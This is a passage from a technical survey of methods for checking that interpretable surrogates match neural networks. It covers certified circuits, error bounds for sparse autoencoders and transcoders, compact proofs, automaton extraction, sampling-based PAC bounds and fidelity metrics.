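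Anani and colleagues mostly score the circuits against correct labels rather than against the full network's outputs. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits were right 95% of the time and the full network 78%, so they must have disagreed on at least 17% of the images. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the figures were 94% and 7%, so they disagreed on at least 87%. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, where a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. These circuits may be good at isolating what is typical of a class, such as crocodiles, but they are poor evidence of how the full network classifies difficult photographs. The language results are more favourable. On three GPT-2 tasks, the full model and the circuits both got every prompt of the familiar kind right, and the certified circuits needed 38% to 75% fewer connections than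 the uncertified ones.

### Replacement layers and reworded sentences

Interpretations based on sparse autoencoders and transcoders can likewise be stable but misleading. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network whose biases are so large that the same harmless features are active for every input. Its interpretation would be perfectly stable but unrelated to the original model. They therefore begin with a bound on how closely the replacement matches the layer it replaces.

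Their condition for a transcoder, which must stay within δ of the MLP layer in every coordinate, applies to a set H of activation vectors at some layer. A sparse autoencoder has to stay equally close to its own input:

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any coordinate. They call a replacement that meets its condition δ-equivalent to the model.

To build H, Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia articles and chose one word in each that has several meanings. They reworded the text before that word, ran every version through the model, recorded the activations at the chosen word, and computed the smallest box that contained them all. Minor rewording replaces one word with a synonym, medium rewording replaces every content word, and major rewording has another language model rewrite the whole sentence.

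The exact worst-case error is too hard to compute, so a verifier and an attack bound it from above and below. The verifier proves that the error never exceeds a threshold δ, and repeated runs with different values of δ make this upper bound as small as possible. The attack searches the box for a point where the error is large, which gives a lower bound. For example, on layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds for the sparse autoencoder were 0.06 and 0.23 with minor rewording, and 0.19 and 1.94 with major rewording.

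In all five models tested, the error grew in later layers. Both the upper and lower bounds on the error rose, so the later replacements are less accurate on these boxes. A loose verifier could have raised the upper bound without any change in the true error, but it would not explain the higher lower bound. In GPT-2, transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders, which have the easier task of reproducing their own input.

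The box contains many points besides the recorded activations, and some may not correspond to any sentence. The upper bound still holds for every recorded rewording and for any other that falls inside the box. But the lower bound may come from a point that no text produces, so the error on real sentences could be smaller. In one example, the request was about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. The attack found a point in the box where all four had dropped out of the top eight. That point may not correspond to any text either, so the example does not show that a synonym alone would remove them.

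### Training for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff also retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors across the box. The certified bound fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder activated an average of 14 features per input, down from 74, so its greater robustness did not come from activating more features.

Retraining made the reconstruction of the original sentences slightly worse. In a separate test with boxes of equal size, it worsened the median bound from 11 to 30 at the smallest radius, 0.01, but improved it from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1. The larger radii are closer to the intended use, since the boxes built from rewordings had a median radius of 0.69. Even after retraining, the median bound on those boxes was about 50, compared with a typical bound below 1 for the ordinary autoencoder in layer 1.

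Ladner and Althoff compute the range of values that each feature can take on the box, because a small output error would not guarantee that the same features stay active. A feature is certain to stay among the strongest 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. After retraining, this test guaranteed only 2 or 3 of the original top 20, little better than before. More of them may stay in the top 20 in practice.

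They suggest that the language model is partly responsible, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the minor rewordings. If rewording changes what the model computes, a faithful replacement should show different features, so features should be required to be stable only where the model itself is stable. This caveat is reasonable, but the 21% figure does not establish how much of the instability comes from the model. It was measured on real sentences, while the test for features covers every point in a box, and the model can also change internally without changing its prediction.

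A proof for the whole model would have to connect the layers. Ladner and Althoff propose giving each block an input box and proving that every output the block can produce from that box lies inside the next block's box. Their current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Even such a proof would compare each replacement with the part it replaces on activations from the original model. If a researcher swaps in all the replacements at once, the later ones receive inputs that contain errors from earlier layers, and those errors can grow as they do when neurons are merged.

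### Turning an interpretation into a proof of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a mechanistic interpretation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They write a program that computes a number from the network's weights, and prove that for any weights this number is never higher than the true accuracy. The interpretation only guides the design of the program, so if it is wrong, the bound is still valid but may be too low to be useful.

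They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They examined one and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of one in a number's value multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so even if the other three numbers are each one below the largest, the largest gets slightly more than half of the attention. The same description fitted all 151 networks.

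This description is a surrogate program that always returns the largest number. Since the program is always right, a proof that the network is right on at least 95% of inputs also proves that the network and the program disagree on at most 5%. So ε is at most 0.05 over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The proof does not rely on a random sample, so it needs no η.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and would be hopeless for longer lists. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and compared the cost of each with the accuracy that it proved. These are averages for four of them:

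| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Take the worst case of each part separately, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the remaining places hold copies of a single smaller number, it is also right when they hold a mixture of those numbers, so the proof only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

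To reduce computation further, some proofs find the worst value of each part of the network separately and add these up, instead of checking every combination of three numbers. Suppose one part contributes 10y to the correct answer's lead and another contributes −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The contributions always cancel, but their separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the proof has to allow for a lead of −10. The correction moves the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking the minimums. In this example it gives the exact answer, 0, and in the experiments it doubled the proved accuracy.

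### What a weak bound means

Gross and colleagues also tested whether more faithful interpretations lead to better bounds. In their interpretation, attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so the matrix of attention scores is close to rank one (a single pattern accounts for nearly all of it). In networks where the matrix was closer to rank one, proofs that relied on this property generally gave higher bounds for the same amount of computation. This supports using the bound as a measure of faithfulness, although even for the proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one explained only about 41% of the variation in the bound.

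A proof can also fail when the interpretation is nearly right. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, each with a simple main pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices one at a time and assumed the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case no short proof can rule out a buildup.

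A high bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence that the interpretation captures what the network needs for the task. A low bound is ambiguous because the interpretation may be wrong or the leftover errors may be hard to bound. The length of the proof matters because running the network on every input gives the best bound without explaining how the network works.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends compact proofs for comparing mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examined a case that needed such a comparison. Two research teams had given conflicting accounts of the algorithm used by networks trained on the same task, combining elements of a mathematical group. For example, a network might have to name the result of applying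 two rearrangements of five objects in turn.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation, computes the right answer's lead in that network, and bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. By the earlier argument about δ and the surrogate's lead, the real network must be right on every input where the lead is larger than the possible difference.

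For rearrangements of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks and ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 inputs. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. These results are evidence for their account, but it fits some of the networks much better than others, and a threefold speedup is small.

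*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines networks that perform modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed limit, as on a clock. Earlier work had explained most of the network but either treated its MLP as a black box or listed the MLP's output for every input. The study found that the MLP's neurons approximate an integral by adding up many small pieces. According to Wu and colleagues, this made it possible to bound the error in linear time.

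### From handwritten proofs to larger models

People wrote all these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. Let e_l be the largest error of the reconstruction at layer l. Then

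e_l ≤ K_l · e_{l−1} + t_l,

where K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. The term t_l is the new error, the distance between what the layer does to the reconstructed activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. At the end, the model's loss is at most the last e_l plus the distance between the final reconstruction and the correct output.

This bound, like the one for merged neurons, can grow exponentially with depth. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

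Part of the new error comes from interactions between features that feed the same neuron. The bound improves if one feature dominates at every neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total input from features at a neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

In one MLP layer, the researchers then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. When training included a suitable penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. So training can make a replacement network easier to reason about, but it has not yet produced a useful guarantee for a complete language model.

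### Rebuilding a network so that it can be verified

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a GPT-2-sized model before verifying a circuit in it. The model already used attention and activation functions that are easier to analyse than the standard ones. Somani removed all 25 normalisation layers, which barely affected performance, and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose words by their identity and position.

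The resulting circuit has three connections and decides whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double. For 1,280 fixed prompts, a solver confirmed that the circuit gives the same answer as a reference program, that irrelevant changes to the prompt do not affect it, and that each connection is necessary for at least some prompts. The answers also stay the same if every coordinate of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

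Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would test most of these claims. The solver adds exact arithmetic and covers the infinitely many small changes to the residual stream. The guarantee covers only how the circuit compares with a program for the task over two possible answers, not the rest of the vocabulary or other prompts. Somani also kept a counterexample from outside the 1,280 prompts.

The rebuilt model may also work differently from the original. In an experiment on a model with only about 8,000 parameters, Somani installed similar programs and retrained the model to restore its behaviour. Its outputs became nearly identical to the original's, but it had learned to bypass the programs. For the larger model, Somani therefore froze every parameter outside the programs, which prevented training from creating a new bypass but left any existing one in place.

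Attempts to find an equally small circuit without rebuilding the model failed. Small circuits often fell just short of being exact on new prompts. For the very similar task of choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, the only exact circuit that Somani extracted kept all 144 attention heads.

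## Guarantees from random sampling

When a proof is not feasible, anyone who can run both models can give them the same random inputs and count how often they disagree. The count gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate ε that is wrong with probability at most η. The method uses only the models' outputs, so the number of inputs it needs does not depend on the size of the network.

### From a count to a bound

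If the surrogate and the original disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that n independent draws show no disagreement is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

An analyst who finds no disagreement can rule out every ε for which this probability is below η. The largest ε that remains is about ln(1/η)/n. With 3,000 draws and η = 0.05, this is 0.001, so the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the two models disagree on at most about 0.1% of inputs.

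If the surrogate disagreed with the network on more than 0.1% of inputs, fewer than 5% of random samples of this size would contain no disagreement. The 95% describes this property of the sampling method, not the probability that this particular surrogate's disagreement rate is at most 0.1%.

If the sample contains disagreements, the Clopper-Pearson method finds the largest ε at which that many or fewer would occur with probability η. One disagreement in 3,000 draws raises the limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. Averages of numbers between 0 and 1, such as an average error, need more samples for an equally tight bound. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) to the measured average, and this margin is 0.022 for 3,000 draws.

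Learning theorists call a guarantee of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to η. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) defines distillation in these terms and gives a provably efficient algorithm for extracting a decision tree from a network that implicitly computes one.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the analyst chose the surrogate before drawing the sample. Three thousand sentences from the same ten documents provide far less information than 3,000 independent draws. An analyst who tests 20 surrogates and keeps one that shows no disagreement has had 20 chances to get that result by luck, so each test has to use η/20, which doubles the limit to 0.2%.

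### Rare and chosen inputs

The hardest assumption to meet is that the draws come from the distribution that matters. The earlier surrogate g(x) = x for the network f(x) = |x| is wrong on every negative input. If 1% of inputs are negative, 3,000 draws will contain about 30 of them, and the test will detect the error. If only one input in 10,000 is negative, the sample will contain none 74% of the time. The surrogate then passes, and the bound of 0.1% is correct even though g is wrong on every negative input.

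A change in the input distribution can make disagreements between the models common. If no group of inputs becomes more than c times as likely as before, the disagreement rate is at most c·ε, so c = 100 raises a bound of 0.1% to 10%. An attacker can search for inputs on which the models differ and use only those, which makes the bound useless. A worst-case bound δ avoids this problem because it does not depend on how likely each input is.

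Samples can support a worst-case claim only with an added assumption about behaviour at the points that were not sampled. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) assume that an unknown system's dynamics are smooth, with a limit on how irregular they can be. They then use independent samples to build a finite abstraction that contains all the system's true behaviours. A useful limit of this kind is hard to find for a large neural network.

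### Testing an extracted automaton

The choice of distribution matters a great deal when researchers extract automata from recurrent networks. Most extraction methods build on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, and an equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails.

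L* treats two prefixes as the same state if the network classifies the resulting strings the same way for every suffix tried so far. Each counterexample supplies a suffix that separates two prefixes, which adds a state. The network can answer a membership query by classifying the string, but it cannot answer an equivalence query.

A simple substitute is to test the proposed automaton on random strings, which is the approach Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine took for neural networks in 2018. L* may propose many automata before it stops, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, therefore make each test larger than the last. The i-th test uses

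n_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/η) + i · ln 2)

draws. An automaton with an error rate above ε passes the i-th test with probability at most e^(−ε·n_i) = η/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most η, however many tests there are. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the first test needs 3,689 draws and the tenth 9,927.

Weiss and colleagues look for counterexamples more deliberately. They divide the network's internal states into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton, starting with a single region. When the two automata disagree about a string, they check the network's answer to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, they split the region that caused the error and continue. Every counterexample is therefore real, and every state in the final automaton reflects a distinction that the network makes on actual strings.

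They compared this search with random sampling on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. Within the same 400-second limit, random sampling produced automata that handled parentheses nested two or three deep, while the directed search reached a depth of eight. On the training strings, the sampled automata agreed with their networks 87% and 94% of the time, and those from the directed search agreed 99.98% of the time.

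Sampling did badly because random strings are rarely both balanced and deeply nested. An automaton that handles nesting correctly to depth two and rejects anything deeper would be wrong only on balanced strings with deeper nesting. Only about 3 in 10 million random ten-character strings are of this kind, so a test with 3,000 random strings would almost never reveal the error. The automaton would have a tiny ε on random strings but still be a poor account of how the network handles parentheses.

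The directed search also exposed faults in the networks. One network had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

However, the search provides no ε. In one experiment it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The search is also of little use when no small automaton fits. For the email network, the last complete proposal had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. A sensible approach is to build the automaton with a directed search and then test it on fresh random strings of the kind the network will receive.

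### Why there is no general test for equality

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model with ReLU neurons is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. Such a network can store a stack of bits as a fraction in one neuron, and two stacks are enough to run any computer program. An algorithm that always decided equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

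The result depends on exact arithmetic and strings of unlimited length. A real computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so a network running on it has finitely many states, and in principle one could compare it with an automaton state by state. But 100 neurons with 32 bits each have up to 2^3200 combinations of values, which is too many to check in practice.

The problem is easier when the network's probabilities for all strings add up to 1. One can then approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any string by listing strings until the rest have a negligible total probability under both models. However, Marzouk and de la Higuera show that finding the largest difference over a finite set of strings is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Sampling avoids these problems because it does not involve proving that the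 two models are equal.

### Transformers and language models

L* needs only a model's outputs, so it can also work on transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses it to extract automata with an output for each state.

Da Silva and Yovine extract automata that read trees, which can represent nesting of any depth. An earlier method for nested languages queried the network only on strings with matched brackets and assumed that it rejected all others. Da Silva and Yovine also query the unmatched strings. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, the earlier method gives an automaton with 2 states and theirs gives one with 53. The extra states describe how the transformer treats unbalanced strings.

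A single unbalanced string that the transformer accepts proves that it has not learned a pure bracket language. As da Silva and Yovine point out, finding no such string during learning is weaker evidence, because L* selects strings to build its model rather than sampling them at random. Their sampled test gives an error bound ε, but only for trees drawn uniformly at random, which may be very different from ordinary input.

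The probabilities that language models output rarely match exactly, so *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to treat probabilities as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance. There may then be no single best way to group the states, as with the approximate merging of neurons.

*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) extracted a probabilistic automaton from GPT-2 when the model could write only numbers between 0 and 1, digit by digit. The study drew 10,000 numbers from each, found no significant difference between the two distributions (p-values from 0.49 to 0.86), and concluded that the automaton is very accurate. But a high p-value means only that the test failed to find a difference. In a second experiment, which allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, a test that sorted the numbers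 into 10 bins found no significant difference (p = 0.76), but a test with 20 bins clearly found one.

Samples of this size give 95% confidence that the true cumulative distributions of the numbers differ by at most about 0.03 more than those of the two samples.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small finite-state machines from recorded runs of language-model agents and uses them to predict the next step, predict failures and stop bad runs early. A machine can predict well and still lack rare steps that the recordings missed. Testing it on new runs could guarantee a limit on how often such steps occur. If 3,000 independent new runs contained no step missing from the machine, we could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of future runs on the same mix of tasks would contain one.

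### Four axioms for a mechanistic claim

All these tests compare outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to test mechanistic faithfulness as well. Its surrogate is a readable program with as many steps as the network has components (layers or blocks, for example).

Let F_i(x) be the network's internal state after i components on input x, and H_i(x) the program's state after i steps. The program's i-th step is h_i. An abstraction map α_i translates network states into program states, and another map β_i translates program states back into network states. Finally, let R_i(s) be the output the network gives if it continues from state s after component i. Palumbo and colleagues require four conditions, which they call axioms, to hold for every i with probability at least 1 − ε over random inputs:

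| Axiom | Condition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | α_i(F_i(x)) = H_i(x) | The states after both have run from the start |
| Component equivalence | α_i(F_i(x)) = h_i(α_{i−1}(F_{i−1}(x))) | One step, starting from the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | R_i(β_i(H_i(x))) = f(x) | The network's output when the program replaces its first i components |
| Component replaceability | R_i(β_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(F_{i−1}(x))))) = f(x) | The network's output when the program replaces only component i |

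The two equivalence axioms check whether the program predicts the network's internal states. The replaceability axioms check whether the program's states can replace the network's own, so they resemble the intervention tests of causal abstraction.

### Results for two small transformers

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of two-part clauses can be true. For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is true if x₁ is true. Their formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign true and false.

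They concluded that the first layer reads the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments make true, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. To describe when each neuron is active, they fitted a small decision tree. These are the ε values at 95% confidence:

| Program step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
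|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.0000374 | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 | 0.0418 |
| Evaluate assignments | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Combine the results | 0.0128 | 0.00433 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |

The smallest value, 0.0000374, is what the equation for zero disagreements gives for the 80,000 test formulas. The 0.182 in the second row is less bad than it looks, because a test formula counts as a match only if the program is right about all 34 neurons. If the errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron would produce this value.

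The program matches the network's final answers much better than its neurons, with an ε of 0.0128 for the answers. The gap is wider for a simpler program, which describes each neuron with a list of assignments, any of which activates it. Its ε is worse for the neurons, at 0.309, but better for the final answers, at 0.0029. Anyone who chose between the two programs by their outputs would pick the one that describes the neurons less accurately.

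The results also depend on the translation maps. The first step matches perfectly only if "x₀ or x₁" counts as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀". If the order has to match, ε rises to 0.849. Ignoring the order seems reasonable, since it makes no logical difference and little difference to the network's second layer. A more questionable choice is that the map back into the network sets active neurons to 2, although a neuron counts as active above 0.5. Replacing the network's early components with the decision-tree program changes 1.3% of the answers with this amplification and up to 24.9% without it, so part of the success comes from the map.

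Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Under that explanation, the network turns the numbers into sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities and picks the answer with the highest total. All four axioms held with an ε of 0.000335, which corresponds to no errors in about 8,900 test pairs. Only 113² = 12,769 pairs exist, so checking them all would be easy and would remove the need for η.

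That perfect score uses a lenient comparison for the middle step, where two states count as equal if they have the same effect on everything that follows. When Palumbo and colleagues instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, ε for that step rose to 1. The explanation therefore predicts the downstream effects but not the exact values inside the network.

### Small errors over many steps

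Component equivalence resembles a bisimulation that holds with high probability, in which the abstraction map pairs the states. An exact bisimulation keeps the two systems matched throughout, but if random exceptions are allowed, the guarantee weakens with each step.

Suppose every component satisfies component equivalence with error rate ε₀. The program and the network still match after i + 1 steps if they matched after i steps and the next component causes no error. The probability of a mismatch therefore grows by at most ε₀ per step:

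P(mismatch after i steps) ≤ i · ε₀.

If each component has a 1% error rate, the upper bound on the overall mismatch rate is 10% for ten components and 100% for a hundred, at which point it is useless. If the errors were independent and never cancelled, the mismatch rate after a hundred components would still be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For the replaceability axioms, even this weak upper bound requires additional assumptions, such as every component being invertible.

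Palumbo and colleagues tested the effect by corrupting the first step of their 2-SAT program so that it replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this should affect nearly 10% of formulas, and ε for the first step rose to about 0.095. The component scores of the later steps did not change, because those tests start from the network's own states. The prefix scores did change, with ε rising from 0.182 to 0.212 for the neurons and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 for the final answer.

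The last figure is much smaller than the first two because many wrong clauses do not change whether a formula is satisfiable. Errors can therefore shrink as well as accumulate from one step to the next, so measuring the error of the whole chain is more informative than adding up the errors of its parts.

These axioms cover only states that the network reaches on typical inputs from the test distribution, whereas a bisimulation covers every pair of states in the relation. For 2-SAT, the test distribution consists of random formulas, half of them satisfiable.

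### Distilled policies with a bound on their value

In reinforcement learning, an agent's choices affect which states it meets next, so errors can build up. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, distil a trained neural policy into a simpler one while learning a small, finite-state model of the environment. A program for checking Markov decision processes can analyse this model. An abstraction map φ sends each real state to a state of the small model.

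The quality of the small model depends on two losses that one can estimate by running the distilled policy. The reward loss, L_r, is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss, L_p, is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's prediction of its next state and the true probabilities.

Let D be the average bisimulation distance between a real state s and φ(s) when both systems follow the distilled policy. After one step, the real next state is again an average distance D from its own image in the model, provided that the policy has settled into its long-run distribution of states. The model's wrong predictions add at most K·L_p, where K is the largest distance between any two of its states. With a discount factor γ,

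D ≤ L_r + γ(D + K·L_p), and so D ≤ (L_r + γ·K·L_p) / (1 − γ).

A bisimulation distance bounds the difference in value, so the small model's estimate of the policy's total reward is off by at most D on average.

The bound is sensitive to the discount factor. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both losses are 0.01. With γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10, K is at most 10, and D is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, K and D can both be as high as 100, which is the whole range of possible values, so the bound is useless.

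By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent draws are enough to estimate a loss between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Consecutive states from one run are not independent, so the draws should come from separate runs or be far apart in time. The transition loss is harder to measure because each visit to a state shows only one outcome. It can be estimated by averaging 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. This never underestimates the loss, but it can greatly overestimate it in a random environment. For example, a model that correctly gives each side of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 would score 0.5 instead of 0.

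The guarantee concerns how the distilled policy performs in the real environment. It does not limit how often that policy chooses a different action from the original network, so safety results for the distilled policy do not automatically apply to the network. The cautious way to use these results is to deploy the distilled policy itself.

### Probability without a sample

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, calculate how often a compressed network stays close to its original without running either on a sample. Like differential verifiers, their method tracks the difference f − g layer by layer, and it ends with two linear functions of the input that bound the difference from above and below. For inputs spread evenly over a small box, the mean and variance of a linear function are easy to compute. Bernstein's inequality then limits how often it rises more than t above its mean:

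P(excess of at least t) ≤ exp( −t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3) ),

where σ² is the variance and M the largest possible deviation from the mean. Taking t as the gap between the mean and a tolerance δ gives the share of the box on which the outputs might differ by more than δ. Because there is no sample, there is no η. An earlier tool, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance and is usually looser when the difference varies little.

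Both inequalities can give very loose bounds. In Li and colleagues' single-input example, Bernstein's inequality gives a lower bound of 23.6% on the probability that the outputs stay within the tolerance, and Hoeffding's gives 13.9%. Calculating the probability directly from the same two linear functions gives 77.8%.

They also tested CIFAR-10 image classifiers pruned by 1% to 15%, letting 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. They measured how far these pixels could move from their original values before the guarantee failed. Requiring closeness on 99.99% of the box instead of all of it increased this distance by only 9% to 20%.

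Random testing is a strong alternative to SimCert for a single box. It works for any architecture, and 30,000 random draws without a violation would also establish 99.99%, with an η of 0.05. SimCert's guarantee has no η, but it assumes that pixels vary independently, which they do not in real photographs.

### Carrying an error rate from the surrogate to the original

A sampled bound on disagreement can also help to show how accurate the original network is. Statistical theory gives good guarantees for simple models, but for large networks its bounds are often so weak that they allow an error rate of 100%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, get around this with a surrogate. Whenever the original f gives a wrong answer, either the surrogate g is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

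P(f is wrong) ≤ P(g is wrong) + P(f and g disagree).

They bound the first term on the right with theory and the second with a sample. The sample has to be fresh, but it needs no labels, so it is easy to collect. Each bound has its own failure probability η, and the combined result fails with probability at most the sum of the two.

If a surrogate g depends on only a few training examples, we can bound its error by testing it on the others. For instance, if 100 of 60,000 examples fully determine g, then by the formula that Bazinet and colleagues use, g's true error rate is at most 7.9 percentage points above its error rate on the remaining examples, at 95% confidence. If f and g then agree on all of 3,000 fresh inputs, the upper limit on f's true error rate is 0.1 points higher than the limit for g.

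The approach makes no assumptions about how f works or was trained. Bazinet and colleagues apply it to image classifiers and to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify product reviews. If an analyst uses the unlabelled sample to choose the surrogate, the bound must include a penalty for the number of candidates, as it does when the analyst tests 20 surrogates.

The bound is loose when f is much more accurate than g. If f is wrong on 5% of inputs and g on 15%, they must disagree on at least 10%, so the bound on f's error is at least 25%. The bound treats every disagreement as a possible error by f, even when only g is wrong, because without labels nobody can tell which one is wrong.

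## Fidelity scores on held-out data

Most work on surrogates reports a fidelity score, which measures how closely the surrogate matches the original model on inputs not used to fit it. Researchers can compute this score for any two models that run on the same inputs, and if the inputs are an independent sample, bounds for random sampling give it a confidence interval. The meaning of a high score depends on the formula and on how well an uninformative surrogate would score.

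### What the common scores reward

For classifiers, the simplest score is label agreement, the share of n test inputs on which the two models choose the same class:

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)].

The bracket counts as 1 when the classes match and 0 otherwise, so the score ignores how confident either model is.

For numerical outputs, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − m)²,

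where m is the average of f's outputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always returns m scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because R² squares the errors, a few large ones can matter more than many small ones. In the running example, g(x) = x matches f(x) = |x| exactly on the 99% of inputs that are not negative. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, R² is only 0.84. Some studies use the squared correlation r² instead, which is more lenient because it ignores differences in scale and offset. A surrogate that returned 2f(x) + 3 would have an r² of 1.

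Divergences compare all the probabilities that two classifiers assign. If the original gives the classes probabilities pⱼ and the surrogate gives them qⱼ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is zero when the original's distribution p and the surrogate's distribution q are equal, and researchers average it over the test inputs. Suppose the original gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A surrogate with 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.23, and one with 0.999 and 0.001 has a divergence of 0.37, although both give the same top class as the original. The second scores worse because KL heavily penalises a surrogate for giving a class almost no probability when the original gives it much more. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric. It is the average of KL(p‖r) and KL(q‖r), where r is the midpoint of p and q, and it never exceeds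 ln 2.

Sparse autoencoders usually get two scores. Variance explained is R² applied to activation vectors:

1 − Σ ‖hᵢ − SAE(hᵢ)‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. This rewards reproducing the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. If one coordinate has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, an autoencoder that drops the second still explains 99%, even if the model's answer depends only on that coordinate.

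Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model's predictions. Let L be the model's usual loss, L_SAE its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ its loss when zeros replace them. The score is

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L).

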